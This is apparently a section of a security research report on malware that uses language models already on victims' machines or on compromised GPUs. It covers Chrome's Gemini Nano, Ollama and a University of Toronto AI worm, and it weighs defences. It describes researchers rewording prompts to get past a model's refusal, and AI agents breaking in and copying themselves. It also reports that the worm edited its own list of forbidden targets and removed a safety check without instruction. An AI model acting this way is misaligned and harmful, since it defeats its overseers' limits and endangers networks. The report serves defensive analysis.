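If the victim's computer already has a model, the attacker doesn't have to deliver one. The malware can be an ordinary small script that doesn't have to contact a model hub, and defenders have no reason to suspect a model file that the user or a software company put there. This removes the objections about size and downloads, though running the model still takes memory and processor time.

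In exchange, the attacker has to use whatever model is already on the machine. Researchers have demonstrated this approach at least three times since October 2025, with models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. These are larger than the models Hortea and colleagues found too unreliable for malware, but smaller than the model that failed most of the hacking tasks in You and colleagues' study.

### Models that the victim installed

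Oesch and colleagues published the first demonstration in October 2025, and it later appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. They assumed that an attacker had taken over an ordinary user's account in an organisation. Their script looked for model software such as Ollama and chose the most capable model it found. The script contained descriptions of the functions it needed but no code for them, so the model wrote the code at run time. The script checked the code's syntax and ran it.

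The finished program secretly deleted files from a dataset used to train a model, and it restarted whenever the computer did. Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from Google, wrote the code for both functions. The paper gives the model's size as 6 billion parameters, but Google never released Gemma 3 in that size. The researchers probably used the 4-billion-parameter version, as they had in their early tests. They don't report how many attempts the demonstration took or how often it failed.

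Those early tests show why it matters that an attacker can't choose the model. Gemma wrote a program to list files but refused to write an attack on a known security flaw. The researchers got past the refusal by rewording the request, but they warn that the same wording may fail on another model. An attacker could prepare for many models or include ready-made code in case the model refuses, but malware that already carries the code gains little from using the model.

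The refused request is not a good test of what the model can do, because it made little technical sense. The request was for a way to read modern Wi-Fi traffic through a 2014 flaw in an encryption library. The paper does not report that the resulting code worked.

Oesch and colleagues suggest that organisations treat a model's refusals as a security feature and "uncensored" models on company computers as a risk. The advice about uncensored models is sensible, but refusals help only when a request looks malicious, and much of what an intruder does looks like routine administration. Gemma did not refuse requests to find files, delete them or create a startup service.

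They also recommend logging every prompt and response, with the user and time, and filtering out suspicious ones. This would give the victim much the same view that a provider has of a hosted model. It should work well for a model on a shared company server but is less dependable on a laptop, where malware with the user's rights may be able to reach the model without passing through the filter.

The number of computers whose owners have installed a model is hard to estimate. Internet scans find only the Ollama servers that accept outside connections. Default installations don't accept them, but malware on the same machine can still use the model, so the scans miss most of the installations that matter here. People who install Ollama are a small group, but they are attractive victims because they are often developers, whose computers tend to hold source code and passwords for company servers.

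### Dreadnode's prototype and Copilot+ PCs

Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ PC label in 2024 for computers with at least 16 GB of memory and a fast neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed to run AI models efficiently. These computers come with a small model from Microsoft's Phi family that Windows programs can use.

*Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) describes malware that the security company Dreadnode prototyped with such computers in mind. Dreadnode wanted to avoid beaconing, the regular contact with an outside server that often exposes malware. The prototype had to find a misconfigured Windows service that ran with administrator rights, exploit it, and create a file as proof. The model repeatedly wrote a little code, ran it and checked the result.

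The prototype succeeded, but Dreadnode's developer had to write special tools so that the model could navigate Windows, and refined the prompt repeatedly. Clark doesn't give a success rate. Penetration testers already have ordinary scripts for this task, so the result doesn't establish that the model did anything a script couldn't.

The prototype also did not use the model that Microsoft ships. It ran Phi-3-mini, a related open-weight model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the developer mentions running it on a gaming desktop, which usually has a powerful GPU. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model of this size can do the task, but weaker evidence that malware could do it with the built-in model on an office laptop.

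The developer refined the prompt with Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted coding agent. A criminal who worked the same way would still be exposed to a provider's monitoring while preparing the malware.

### Chrome's built-in model

The most detailed study is of Gemini Nano, a small Google model that many people don't know they have. Chrome downloads it to suitable computers and uses it to summarise pages, help users write and warn them about scams. Websites can also send it prompts through an interface that became a stable part of Chrome with version 148, according to Google (2026). Google supplies the model as part of its own products, so it is not open-weight in the usual sense. An attacker can therefore get local inference without an open-weight model.

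In *Living off the Local Model* (November 2026), William Fleshman of the US Army Cyber Institute and Joseph Lucas of Nvidia tested what an intruder could do with it. They assumed the attacker could already run programs as an ordinary user, perhaps after a phishing email, and wanted to search the machine without contacting an AI provider. They wrote a small agent harness that used only Chrome and software that came with the operating system.

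Chrome normally requires the user to interact with a page before it downloads the model, but this check did not stop an attacker who was already on the machine. Fleshman and Lucas reported the problem to Google, which marked it "Won't Fix". Under Google's policy, Chrome does not try to defend against code that already runs with the user's rights. The policy has some justification, because such code could read the user's files anyway, but it leaves the defence to whoever manages the computer.

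The model takes up 2 to 4 GB. On a laptop with an 8 GB GPU, it answered a prompt in about 1.4 seconds using the GPU and about 3.7 seconds using the processor alone. At one prompt per file, it could process 10,000 files in about 4 hours on the GPU or 10 hours on the processor. The test laptop was powerful, with a 32-thread processor, so an ordinary office laptop would probably take longer.

Another limit is the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Gemini Nano's window holds 9,216 tokens, or about 6,900 English words, and the instructions and the results of earlier steps count toward that limit. A long contract would not fit, so the harness would have to feed it to the model in pieces.

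### How well it sorted files and emails

Fleshman and Lucas measured most tasks with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Find code files that contain passwords or keys, among files with realistic decoys | F1 of 0.77 |
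| The same, among ordinary code files | F1 of 0.91 |
| Name the type of secret in a file | F1 of 0.68 |
| Find emails that contain any personal data | F1 of 0.92 |
| Find emails with contact details, financial data or government identifiers | F1 of 0.74 |
| Name the type of personal data in an email | F1 of 0.68 |
| Recognise the subject of a photograph, out of ten possibilities | 98% correct |
| Choose and fill in the right tool call, or decline when no tool fits | 86% correct |

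In both tests, the model found 93% of the files with real secrets. Of the files it flagged, 65% held real secrets in the test with decoys (such as placeholder passwords) and 90% did in the test with ordinary files.

Precision would be much lower on a real computer, because few of its files contain secrets. In the first test, half of the 500 files contained secrets. If the second test had the same proportion, a precision of 0.90 means that the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless files. On a computer with 10,000 files, 100 of which contain secrets, the model would find 93 of those but also flag about 1,000 harmless files, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

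That still helps an attacker, who would have about 1,100 files to examine or steal instead of 10,000. But ordinary programs that look for the patterns of passwords and keys can also narrow the search, and much faster. Fleshman and Lucas did not run such a program on the same files, so it is unclear how much the model adds.

The email scores also need some caution because they measure how often two AI models agreed. The researchers used real messages from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, but treated another model's labels as correct. The labelling model has only 350 million parameters and only detects personal data, so an attacker who mainly wanted to find such data could use a much smaller model than Gemini Nano, though they would have to deliver it to the victim's machine.

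When given several functions to call, the model chose correctly 92% of the time. It did worst when none of them suited the request. In a quarter of these cases, it made up a plausible-looking call when it should have done nothing. In a real intrusion, such a mistake could run a pointless command that security software might notice.

### The simulated operation

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these abilities in a simulated operation. The model had to read a password from an artificial webcam picture of a sticky note, use it to open an encrypted archive, and look through the five files inside. One contained an SSH private key, which lets its holder log in to other machines, and the model had to copy that file to a folder from which an attacker could steal it.

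Given an open-ended instruction to recover any credentials, the model completed the operation in 60% of trials. It handled the individual steps well but planned badly. It sometimes failed to recognise that it should copy a credential it had found, and it used up its 20 allowed steps on needless actions.

The researchers then gave the model a numbered plan, and the harness kept a checklist of what the model had done. With these changes, the model succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82%). In two of the failures, it copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it misread the password, kept retrying, and had too few steps left to finish once it got the password right.

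The plan may not account for all of the improvement, because the second version also named the SSH key as the target. The success rates are also imprecise. With 50 trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 90%, and the paper does not give the number of trials behind the 60% figure.

Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model is unreliable at planning but reliably carries out a plan that an operator supplies. However, anyone who can write this plan already knows about the note on the desk and the archive on the disk. A conventional script could then open the archive and find the key by searching for the standard line of text that begins such keys. The model clearly helped only with reading the photograph.

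Gemini Nano seems better suited to sorting through files that nobody has looked at yet, where occasional mistakes matter less.

### How many computers have a built-in model

The number of computers with Gemini Nano is unknown. Chrome has 3.8 billion users, according to The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague*, but that includes people who use Chrome on phones, where the model is not available, so the number of possible installations is far lower.

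Google (2024) lists the requirements for a computer to run it:

- at least 22 GB of free disk space
- either a GPU with more than 4 GB of its own memory, or 16 GB of ordinary memory and a processor with at least four cores
- an unmetered internet connection

Most of the required free space is a safety margin. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reports that the installed model takes up about 4 GB. A typical office laptop with 16 GB of memory meets these requirements if its disk is not too full, but an 8 GB laptop without a separate GPU does not. Sims, in *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model*, checked two Windows 11 computers that were a few years old and found both ineligible.

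Sims also cites Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer who estimated the environmental cost of sending the model to hundreds of millions or billions of devices. Billions must be too high, since probably fewer than two billion desktops and laptops are in use. Hundreds of millions is a plausible guess.

Not every eligible computer has the model at any given time. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome downloads the model when a website or feature first needs it and deletes it if the disk gets too full. Deletion can happen in the middle of a task, which would disrupt malware that relied on the model. But a missing model is a small obstacle, because Chrome will download it from Google. Every update is also a complete new copy, so a download of several gigabytes from Google to Chrome is normal and would not look suspicious.

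Google has also introduced a much smaller model, with 197 million parameters, for weaker computers. It is unlikely to help an attacker much, because it handles particular features such as summarising, and models of that size almost never produced working code in Hortea and colleagues' tests.

Microsoft is adding interfaces similar to Google's to its Edge browser that use a Phi model. According to Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model*, Edge downloads a local model automatically unless an administrator blocks it.

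The available figures for computers with AI hardware count sales. Omdia's *US PC Shipments Fell 7.0% in 1Q26, Marking Steepest Decline Since 2023* (2026) reports that 44% of PCs shipped in the US in the first quarter, or about 7 million, were AI-capable. Large companies in particular are buying more of them. But an AI-capable computer doesn't necessarily have a language model installed, and most computers in use were made before this year.

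In September 2025, Counterpoint Research's *AI advanced PCs to surpass half of global shipments in 2026* forecast even faster growth. Since then, AI data centres have bought so much memory that PC prices have risen, and Omdia expects US shipments to fall by 14.4% in 2026. TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026) points out that Microsoft's newest Surface range includes models with only 8 GB of memory, half of what a Copilot+ PC needed.

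Microsoft stopped using the Copilot+ name for new computers in September 2026 but kept the features. It has also tested some of them on ordinary GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years* (2026). If Microsoft releases the GPU versions, computers would no longer need an NPU to run those features.

### Turning the model off

An organisation that manages its employees' browsers can prevent all this with a setting. Fleshman and Lucas tested four Chrome policies, none of which is on by default:

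| Chrome policy | Does it stop an intruder from using the model? | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the built-in AI interfaces | Yes | Web applications that rely on them stop working |
| Forbid the local model | Yes, and Chrome deletes any existing copy | All features that run on the local model |
| Forbid remote debugging | Only partly | Automated control of the browser, which developers use for testing |
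| Turn off developer tools | Only partly | The tools that web developers use to inspect pages |

The first two are clearly the ones to use. For a company whose staff never use Chrome's AI features, blocking the model has little downside and frees 4 GB of disk space, but it may reduce protection against scams. A Google spokesperson quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* says the model helps power scam detection, so a company that removes it should check that something else protects its staff.

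The US Defense Department's security guide for Chrome on Windows already had a rule against the model, dated May 2025, a year and a half before Fleshman and Lucas' study. STIG Viewer's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled* (2025) reproduces the rule. The department rates a violation as medium severity. The rule doesn't mention malware, so the department may simply have wanted to remove a feature it didn't need.

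Each policy covers only one browser. Edge has its own versions of the first two, so a company that sets them only in Chrome leaves Edge's model available. Neither browser's policies apply to Ollama or the Phi model in Windows.

People who manage their own computers can turn off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings. Digital Trends' *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation with important answers* (2026) reports that this is the only method Google supports, and that Chrome may download the model again if the user only deletes the files. The switch is weaker protection than a company policy because malware running as the user could presumably turn it back on, whereas changing a policy for the whole computer normally takes administrator rights.

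### Signs that defenders can look for

If an organisation wants to keep the model, it has to watch for misuse on the computer itself, because inference sends nothing over the network. Fleshman and Lucas propose three signals:

- a script starts Chrome, instead of the user, and gives it a separate profile
- the same script accepts a connection from Chrome on the same machine
- model files turn up in a Chrome profile that never downloaded them

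The researchers based these on what they saw on their own test machine and have not checked them against logs from a working company, so nobody knows how many false alarms they would cause. The first would probably cause many in a software company, where developers routinely use scripts to start Chrome and test websites, but it should be rare enough in an accounts department to investigate.

Security software can also detect the harness's behavior. Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, flagged one of the researchers' fuller harnesses because its ability to take screenshots and move the mouse made it resemble a well-known hacking toolkit. Defender did not flag the smaller harness used in the simulated operation. The researchers don't report testing either harness against a commercial EDR product with security staff watching the alerts, so these results are weak evidence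 of what would happen at a well-defended company.

Malware that only sorts documents gives defenders the least suspicious behaviour to detect, because it does little besides read files and prompt the model. Many legitimate programs, including backup and search software, also read files in bulk. The decoy files that Raz and colleagues suggested as a defence may help, although backup software will open them too.

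### What Google can see and change

Google distributes Gemini Nano but does not see what people ask it, so it cannot inspect prompts for misuse. It also has no account or API key to cut off. The spokesperson quoted by Thurrott presents local processing as a benefit, since the features work "without sending your data to the cloud".

Google still has more control than a developer that has published a model's weights. Chrome checks for new versions of the model when it starts and installs them automatically, so Google could send out a version that refuses more requests, or change how programs reach the model. Any update might stop an attacker's prompts from working, even if it was made for another reason. But Google can't use updates to single out an attacker, because they would reach every user. Updates also help attackers, because Google wants the model to get better at reading and summarising,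 which are the abilities an intruder needs.

Fleshman and Lucas suggest that browsers send the organisation that manages the computer reports of which websites or local pages used the model and how often. Sorting 10,000 files would then appear as thousands of sessions or prompts from a page that no employee recognises, which would be much better evidence than a script starting Chrome. They also suggest that browsers show the user when the model is running, as they do for the camera and microphone. That could help people at home, who have no security team to read reports, but only if they are at the computer and notice.

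Reports of this kind would restore part of what a provider sees. They would show that something had used the model, but would include the prompts only if browsers recorded them, and prompts may contain an employee's private messages. Each organisation would also see only its own computers, so it could not connect attacks on different victims as Anthropic did in September 2025.

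## A worm that runs its model on compromised GPUs: the Toronto experiment

An office laptop can hold only a small model, and small models have so far been bad at hacking. Malware could get around this by finding one powerful machine on the victim's network, running a larger model there, and letting every other infected machine use it. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto and three other institutions published tests of a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help) that works this way. Their experiment is the strongest evidence so far that malware can use a capable model without relying on a provider.

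### One model for many machines

Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a flaw in Windows, so patching that flaw stopped it from spreading. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a worm could instead use a language model to work out a different attack for each machine.

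The Toronto researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 without training it further. They have withheld its name to avoid helping attackers. The model runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, which is enough for a model many times larger than the 8-billion-parameter one that completed 10.9% of its hacking tasks in You and colleagues' study.

When the worm takes over a machine with such a GPU, it tries to install a copy of the model there. Infected machines without such a GPU run only the worm's ordinary software and forward their requests to a machine that has the model. An infected security camera could therefore attack other devices using a model too large to run on a laptop.

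With shared inference, the worm needs only one machine that can run the model and that the others can reach, so what the average computer can run no longer matters much.

### How much the harness helps

Guan and colleagues report that models that fit on one GPU lose track of passwords they found earlier, repeat attacks that have already failed, and write code with syntax errors. The worm's agent harness compensates by recording what the worm has found, making the model move on after repeated failures, and supplying facts about the type of flaw it is trying to exploit. Ordinary code handles routine jobs that the model tends to get wrong.

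The model often made mistakes when it installed the worm's software on a new machine by itself, so the researchers wrote tools to do it, and the model had to step in only when the tools failed. The worm launched a working copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into, and much of that success was due to these conventionally programmed tools.

The researchers conclude that harness design limits offensive AI more than model ability does. They cite Incalmo, an earlier hacking system that used hosted models and succeeded on 37 of 40 test networks after its developers redesigned the harness. But they don't report running their own model with a simpler harness, so it is unclear how much of the worm's success came from the harness and how much from using a bigger model than You and colleagues used.

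If they are right, tests of a model by itself will understate what an attacker can do with it. Writing a harness takes skill, but because it is software, an attacker who has one can copy it for free and use it with a better model later.

The harness can also make up for a model's outdated knowledge. Three of the test machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines.

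Goldman (2026) reports in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that the worm could read new security advisories online, but the test network had no internet access, and the worm got its information from a knowledge base. For two of the three machines, the knowledge base included public instructions for exploiting the flaw. The test is good evidence that the model can follow new instructions, but it doesn't establish that the model can find them.

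### A week on a 33-machine network

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's Linux and Windows computers and smaller devices, such as a printer and a camera. Each machine had at least one realistic weakness, such as outdated software or a reused password. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from a single machine, with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses, and ran for seven days without human help.

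| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified a vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% |
| Launched a working copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 70% of the whole network. The paper gives the figure as 73.8%, which news reports rounded to nearly three quarters, but that is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.

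Most individual attempts to exploit a machine failed. The paper reports a success rate of 44% and attributes two thirds of the failures to malformed attack code. Its per-machine counts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, so the 44% figure probably excludes some failures, such as attempts in which the model never identified the flaw.

The worm made up for its failures by retrying. On one server, only 11 of 34 attempts succeeded, but that was enough to take over the server in most of the 15 runs. Retrying had not helped You and colleagues' smaller model, which failed on the same services every time. It did not always help the worm either. On the hardest machine, the worm succeeded once in 54 attempts.

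### Whose GPUs ran the model

In the 15 main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the target network, not on the machines the worm had compromised. The researchers pooled the GPUs so that they could do all the runs at the same time. Each infected machine passed its requests back to the machine that had infected it, and so on to the first machine, which sent them to the pool. The pool stood in for machines that the worm would have compromised earlier on other networks.

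To the victim, this looks much like PromptLock's private server. Inference ran remotely, and every request left through the same machine. Defenders could probably have cut off every copy of the worm from its model by disconnecting that machine.

Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point of failure because copies can switch to another GPU machine if one goes down. This claim is about the full design, which the main runs did not test.

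In one run, the researchers accidentally left a file containing the network's administrator passwords among the worm's files, and the worm found the passwords and shared them between copies. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which then spread across the network again. This run, which they excluded from the results, suggests that an incomplete clean-up may achieve little, although few worms would have every password.

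In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the worm could install its model on the five machines on the network meant to have GPUs. They gave the worm administrator access, so it did not have to break in. It got the model running and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It launched a copy without its own model in 30 of 32 (93.8%). With so few attempts, the true success rate for installing the model could easily be from 50% to 80%.

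Combining the two experiments gives a rough idea of how the full worm might have done. In the main runs, the worm typically broke into about four of the five GPU machines. If it had then installed the model on 68.8% of those, it would have had about three working GPUs, compared with an average of two per run in the shared pool.

Three GPUs by the end of the week would have been plenty, but the worm had access to the pool from the first minute. A worm that started with one GPU could have run fewer requests at a time while it looked for more GPUs. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the real spread might be slower for this reason.

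Palisade Research had tested breaking in and installing the model together a month earlier, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 28 of 48 runs and installed a working copy of itself there in 16 (33%). It therefore copied itself in 57% of the runs where it gained control, which is not far from the Toronto worm's 68.8%. Palisade's figures exclude 11 runs in which the model refused the task.

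In another demonstration, the same model spread from one rented server to three others in different countries in 2 hours 41 minutes. Conditions were much easier than a worm would face on a company network, because the researchers told the model which server to attack, and each server had a suitable GPU and one simple flaw.

| What the worm has to do | Toronto, main runs | Toronto, GPU test | Air and colleagues |
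|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | Yes | No, the researchers gave it access | Yes |
| Install its model on a compromised GPU machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spread across many different kinds of machine | Yes | No | No |
| Use a compromised GPU to attack from machines without one | No | No | No |
| Get past security software | No | No | No |

No experiment covers the fourth row, the main novelty of the design. It may not be especially difficult, since forwarding worked with the outside pool and installing the model usually worked. But Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating separately demonstrated steps as a demonstration of the whole attack, and the warning applies here.

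### A network with no defenders

The target network had no EDR, antivirus or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues set it up this way to study how well the worm could attack, and they gave the worm no means of hiding. They say their results don't show whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or survive on a monitored network.

Security experts disagreed about how worried to be. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", the Anthropic model that had unsettled security teams that spring by finding large numbers of software flaws. He reasoned that anyone can download a model like the worm's. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, called the research a warning sign but said monitoring and login controls at real companies could greatly change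 the outcome.

O'Reilly's caution seems right for a well-defended company, partly because the worm spread slowly. It took about five days to reach half the network, since each target required hundreds of requests to the model. A security team that noticed something on the first day would have had time to respond.

Many companies would not notice the worm on the first day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion, and the Toronto experiment was over by then. The worm's slowness therefore helps only companies that watch their networks closely. Guan and colleagues also expect the worm to get faster as hardware and models improve.

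Nobody appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. Replicating the work would be difficult because the researchers have withheld the code, the name of the model and parts of the method. The University of Toronto is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access.

### Are vendor controls "structurally irrelevant"?

Guan and colleagues argue that safety controls such as refusals and rate limits are "structurally irrelevant" to stopping the worm because it needs no commercial AI platform. They are right as far as the model's developer is concerned, and the same is true for any open-weight model that attackers run themselves.

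The model's own refusals are also weak protection. In Air and colleagues' tests, one open-weight model refused in 62% of runs against the first target and in none against the second.

But an attacker may still want to use a provider for some requests. Most of the worm's failed attempts came from badly written attack code, and a stronger hosted model would probably write better code. Guan and colleagues kept the worm from using any API keys it found on its victims' machines, but note that a future worm could use them. The provider would then see some of the worm's requests. An attacker might accept this if the worm could go back to its own model when the keys stopped working.

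The claim also covers only AI vendors. If the GPU is in a rented cloud server, the cloud company can shut the server down, whatever model it runs. How much this matters depends on where the large GPUs are.

### Where the large GPUs are

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. They base this on about $472 billion of data-centre revenue, reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 for recent GPUs, and an outside count for 2023. Dividing that revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from networking equipment, so the estimate may be somewhat high.

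Another estimate also suggests a lower number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 total equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. That total includes other companies' chips and counts a chip faster than an H100 as more than one. Still, millions of GPUs could clearly run the worm's model.

Most AI chips are outside ordinary company networks. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%. Other cloud companies and AI developers own some of the remaining quarter or so, which leaves only part of it to ordinary businesses, universities and hospitals.

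These figures show who owns the GPUs but not who uses them, so they can't establish who monitors them. All five companies except Meta rent out computing power. A company that rents a GPU server usually manages its passwords and software itself, and may do so badly. The espionage group UNC6508 has already installed models on its victims' cloud systems, so attackers can reach some of this hardware.

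A cloud company can usually tell how busy a rented server is, but heavy use is normal because customers rent GPUs to run AI models. It typically can't read the requests sent to the model either. It can shut down the server, much as a model provider can revoke an API key, but it can't see what the attacker is doing as the provider can, so it would probably need a tip-off. Shutting down one server would also do less than revoking a key if the worm had other servers.

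The customer has a better chance of noticing, because the worm needs most of a large GPU's memory. If the GPU is running the customer's model, the worm's model may not fit, or the customer's work may crash. An idle GPU is a better target, but renting one costs money, so companies have a reason to look for idle machines and turn them off.

For a given victim, what matters is whether its network contains at least one suitable GPU. If a share *p* of all machines have one and they are spread evenly, the chance that a network of *n* machines has at least one is

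chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that one machine in 500 has a suitable GPU. A network of 1,000 machines would have an 86% chance of containing at least one, while an office with 50 machines would have a 10% chance. Real GPUs are not spread evenly, and an AI company may have hundreds while a large chain of shops has none. In the Toronto network, five of 33 machines counted as GPU machines, so it resembled an AI company more than a chain of shops.

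Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of malware outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and easy to break into. On a network without such a server, the worm would have to send its requests to a GPU elsewhere, over a connection that defenders can block. It would have little advantage over malware that uses someone else's open Ollama server.

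More networks will have a suitable machine in the future. Nvidia's RTX Spark computers have 128 GB of memory, so they could hold a model that needs an 80 GB GPU, although they would run it more slowly.

### What the worm's traffic looks like

Forwarding requests inside the network avoids the outside connection that exposes malware like LameHug, but it creates traffic between machines that may never have communicated before. If attacking one machine takes 300 requests of 8,000 tokens each, they come to about 10 MB of text, too little to notice on an office network.

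The traffic's route is more suspicious than its volume. A printer would not normally send long messages to an engineer's workstation. Each copy in the main runs also relayed its requests through the machine that had infected it. The worm averaged about five generations of copies per run, so some requests must have crossed several machines.

Many companies monitor connections to the internet more closely than connections between their own machines, so they might miss the worm's requests to its model. A company that records internal traffic could read the requests, because this worm does not encrypt them. They would include what the worm had found and what it planned to try, which is much of what a provider would see if it hosted the model. A real attacker would presumably encrypt the requests.

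Installing the model is much more conspicuous than using it. The largest open-weight model in Air and colleagues' study took up about 119 GB, which would take at least 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit network. Experts who spoke to Live Science thought that moving such large files across a monitored company network would attract attention, and O'Reilly made the same point about the Toronto worm. This advantage for defenders will shrink as models get smaller.

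Shared inference weakens the objection because the worm has to deliver the model only to GPU machines, where large model files are common, rather than to every machine it infects.

### Proposed defences

Guan and colleagues list three signs of their worm that network monitoring could detect: connections on unusual ports, automatic installation of new login keys, and reuse of passwords across many machines. None of these depends on where the model runs. The researchers warn that these signs come from a prototype that doesn't hide, and that an attacker could have the model look for ways to avoid them.

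They also recommend fixing flaws faster, with AI tools to help find them. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, similarly says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that the technology that lets a worm find weaknesses can also help defenders repair them. Patching one flaw does less against this worm than it did against WannaCry, because the worm can look for another. But it can't enter a machine with no usable flaw, and the experiment included no such machines.

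The most promising defence is segmentation, dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the others it needs. Guan and colleagues say on their lab's website that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach. They did not test this, but it is reasonable to expect because their network had no segmentation. The Hacker News (2026) recommends isolating GPU machines especially, and looking for models running on unexpected machines.

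Isolating the GPU machines could also protect the rest of the network, because infected machines that can't reach a model can't plan new attacks. But the isolation has to be thorough, because if an engineer's laptop can reach both the GPU server and the office network, the worm can break into the server through the laptop and then relay requests to the model through it.

The network, and not just software on each computer, also has to enforce these limits. Several times, the worm edited its list of forbidden addresses so that it could attack a machine on the list. It also removed a safety check that stopped new copies from starting. Nobody had told it to do either. The researchers' outer barriers held because they ran on the computers hosting the virtual machines, which the worm could not access. Malware with administrator rights could likewise try to switch off security software or delete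 logs on a machine it has taken over, so defenders need to run some of their monitoring elsewhere.

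## How conspicuous local inference is: the comparison with cryptocurrency mining

Running a language model takes gigabytes of memory and keeps a processor or GPU busy. Hortea and colleagues expected this to alert the victim, so they tested only very small models. If they are right, the victim is likely to notice an attacker who runs a model locally to avoid the provider's monitoring.

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of this idea. Miners earn cryptocurrency by doing enormous numbers of calculations, and criminals have long installed mining software on other people's computers so that the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. Like a local model, this software puts a heavy load on the victim's machine. If that load reliably exposed malware, illicit mining should have mostly died out by now.

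### How common mining is and how long it lasts

Illicit mining is still common. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) reports that the company's security software detected mining attacks on 213,003 users' computers in the second quarter, about three times the number attacked with ransomware. The number of new miner variants almost doubled from the previous quarter, to 6,067. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes attackers installing XMRig, a popular mining program, within about 48 hours of the announcement of a serious web-software flaw in late 2025.

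Kaspersky counts only the miners it detects, so its figures are evidence that criminals find mining worthwhile, not that mining is hard to detect. According to TechTarget, security professionals generally consider mining noisy and easy to spot.

A miner called perfctl is an exception. Aqua Security's *perfctl* reports that the miner had been attacking Linux servers for three to four years and had probably infected thousands. It stops mining when somebody logs in and resumes when the server is idle. It also replaces some of the tools an administrator would use to find it.

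Server owners noticed that something was using up their processors. Aqua Security found complaints about perfctl on at least a dozen forums, in languages from Spanish to Korean, but the replies did not link to any researcher's analysis, and nobody had published a proper explanation.

Miners have also lasted a long time on Macs. *Macs Do Get Malware* (Ord, 2021) reports that OSAMiner, which criminals packaged with pirated games and office software, had probably been circulating since at least 2015. Intego's *Cryptojacking Mac malware Honkbox found in pirated apps* describes another miner, which pauses whenever the user opens Activity Monitor, the Mac program that lists what is using the processor.

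These are unusually successful miners, and the durations are for whole campaigns, so a single infected computer may have been cleaned up much sooner. Still, the durations suggest that heavy load does not reliably expose an infection on machines that no security team watches, such as home computers and neglected servers.

### Mining on Ollama servers

Attackers try to install cryptocurrency miners on some of the computers people use to run language models. Akamai set up a honeypot that looked like an open Ollama server, and attackers used Ollama's interface to try to make it download and run their software. The software included a miner limited to 50% of the processor and named to look like part of the operating system.

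Most miners connect to a pool, a service that divides the work among many computers and shares out the reward. Defenders can detect and block connections to known pools. This miner sent its traffic through a peer-to-peer network instead, so defenders had no single address to block. Akamai recommends looking for the unusual kinds of connection such a network needs.

The case is evidence about stolen computing power rather than malicious inference, because the attackers found what looked like a machine with a language model and chose to mine on it. But their software could also run any command that Ollama's owner could, so the same access would have let them use the model. The owner of a real Ollama server also expects it to be busy at odd times, so extra load is less suspicious there than on most machines.

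### How defenders catch miners

Defenders use other signs of mining besides load. *STRIKE* (2026), a review of cybercrime, lists unusual processor or GPU activity, especially on idle machines, along with connections to mining pools and suspicious lookups of internet addresses.

Security software can also recognise the type of calculation a processor is doing. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes how Defender antivirus reads performance counters built into Intel processors. An attacker can disguise a miner's code, but the processor still has to do the same repetitive calculations, and a machine-learning model looks for that pattern. Microsoft says the feature is on by default when Defender is running.

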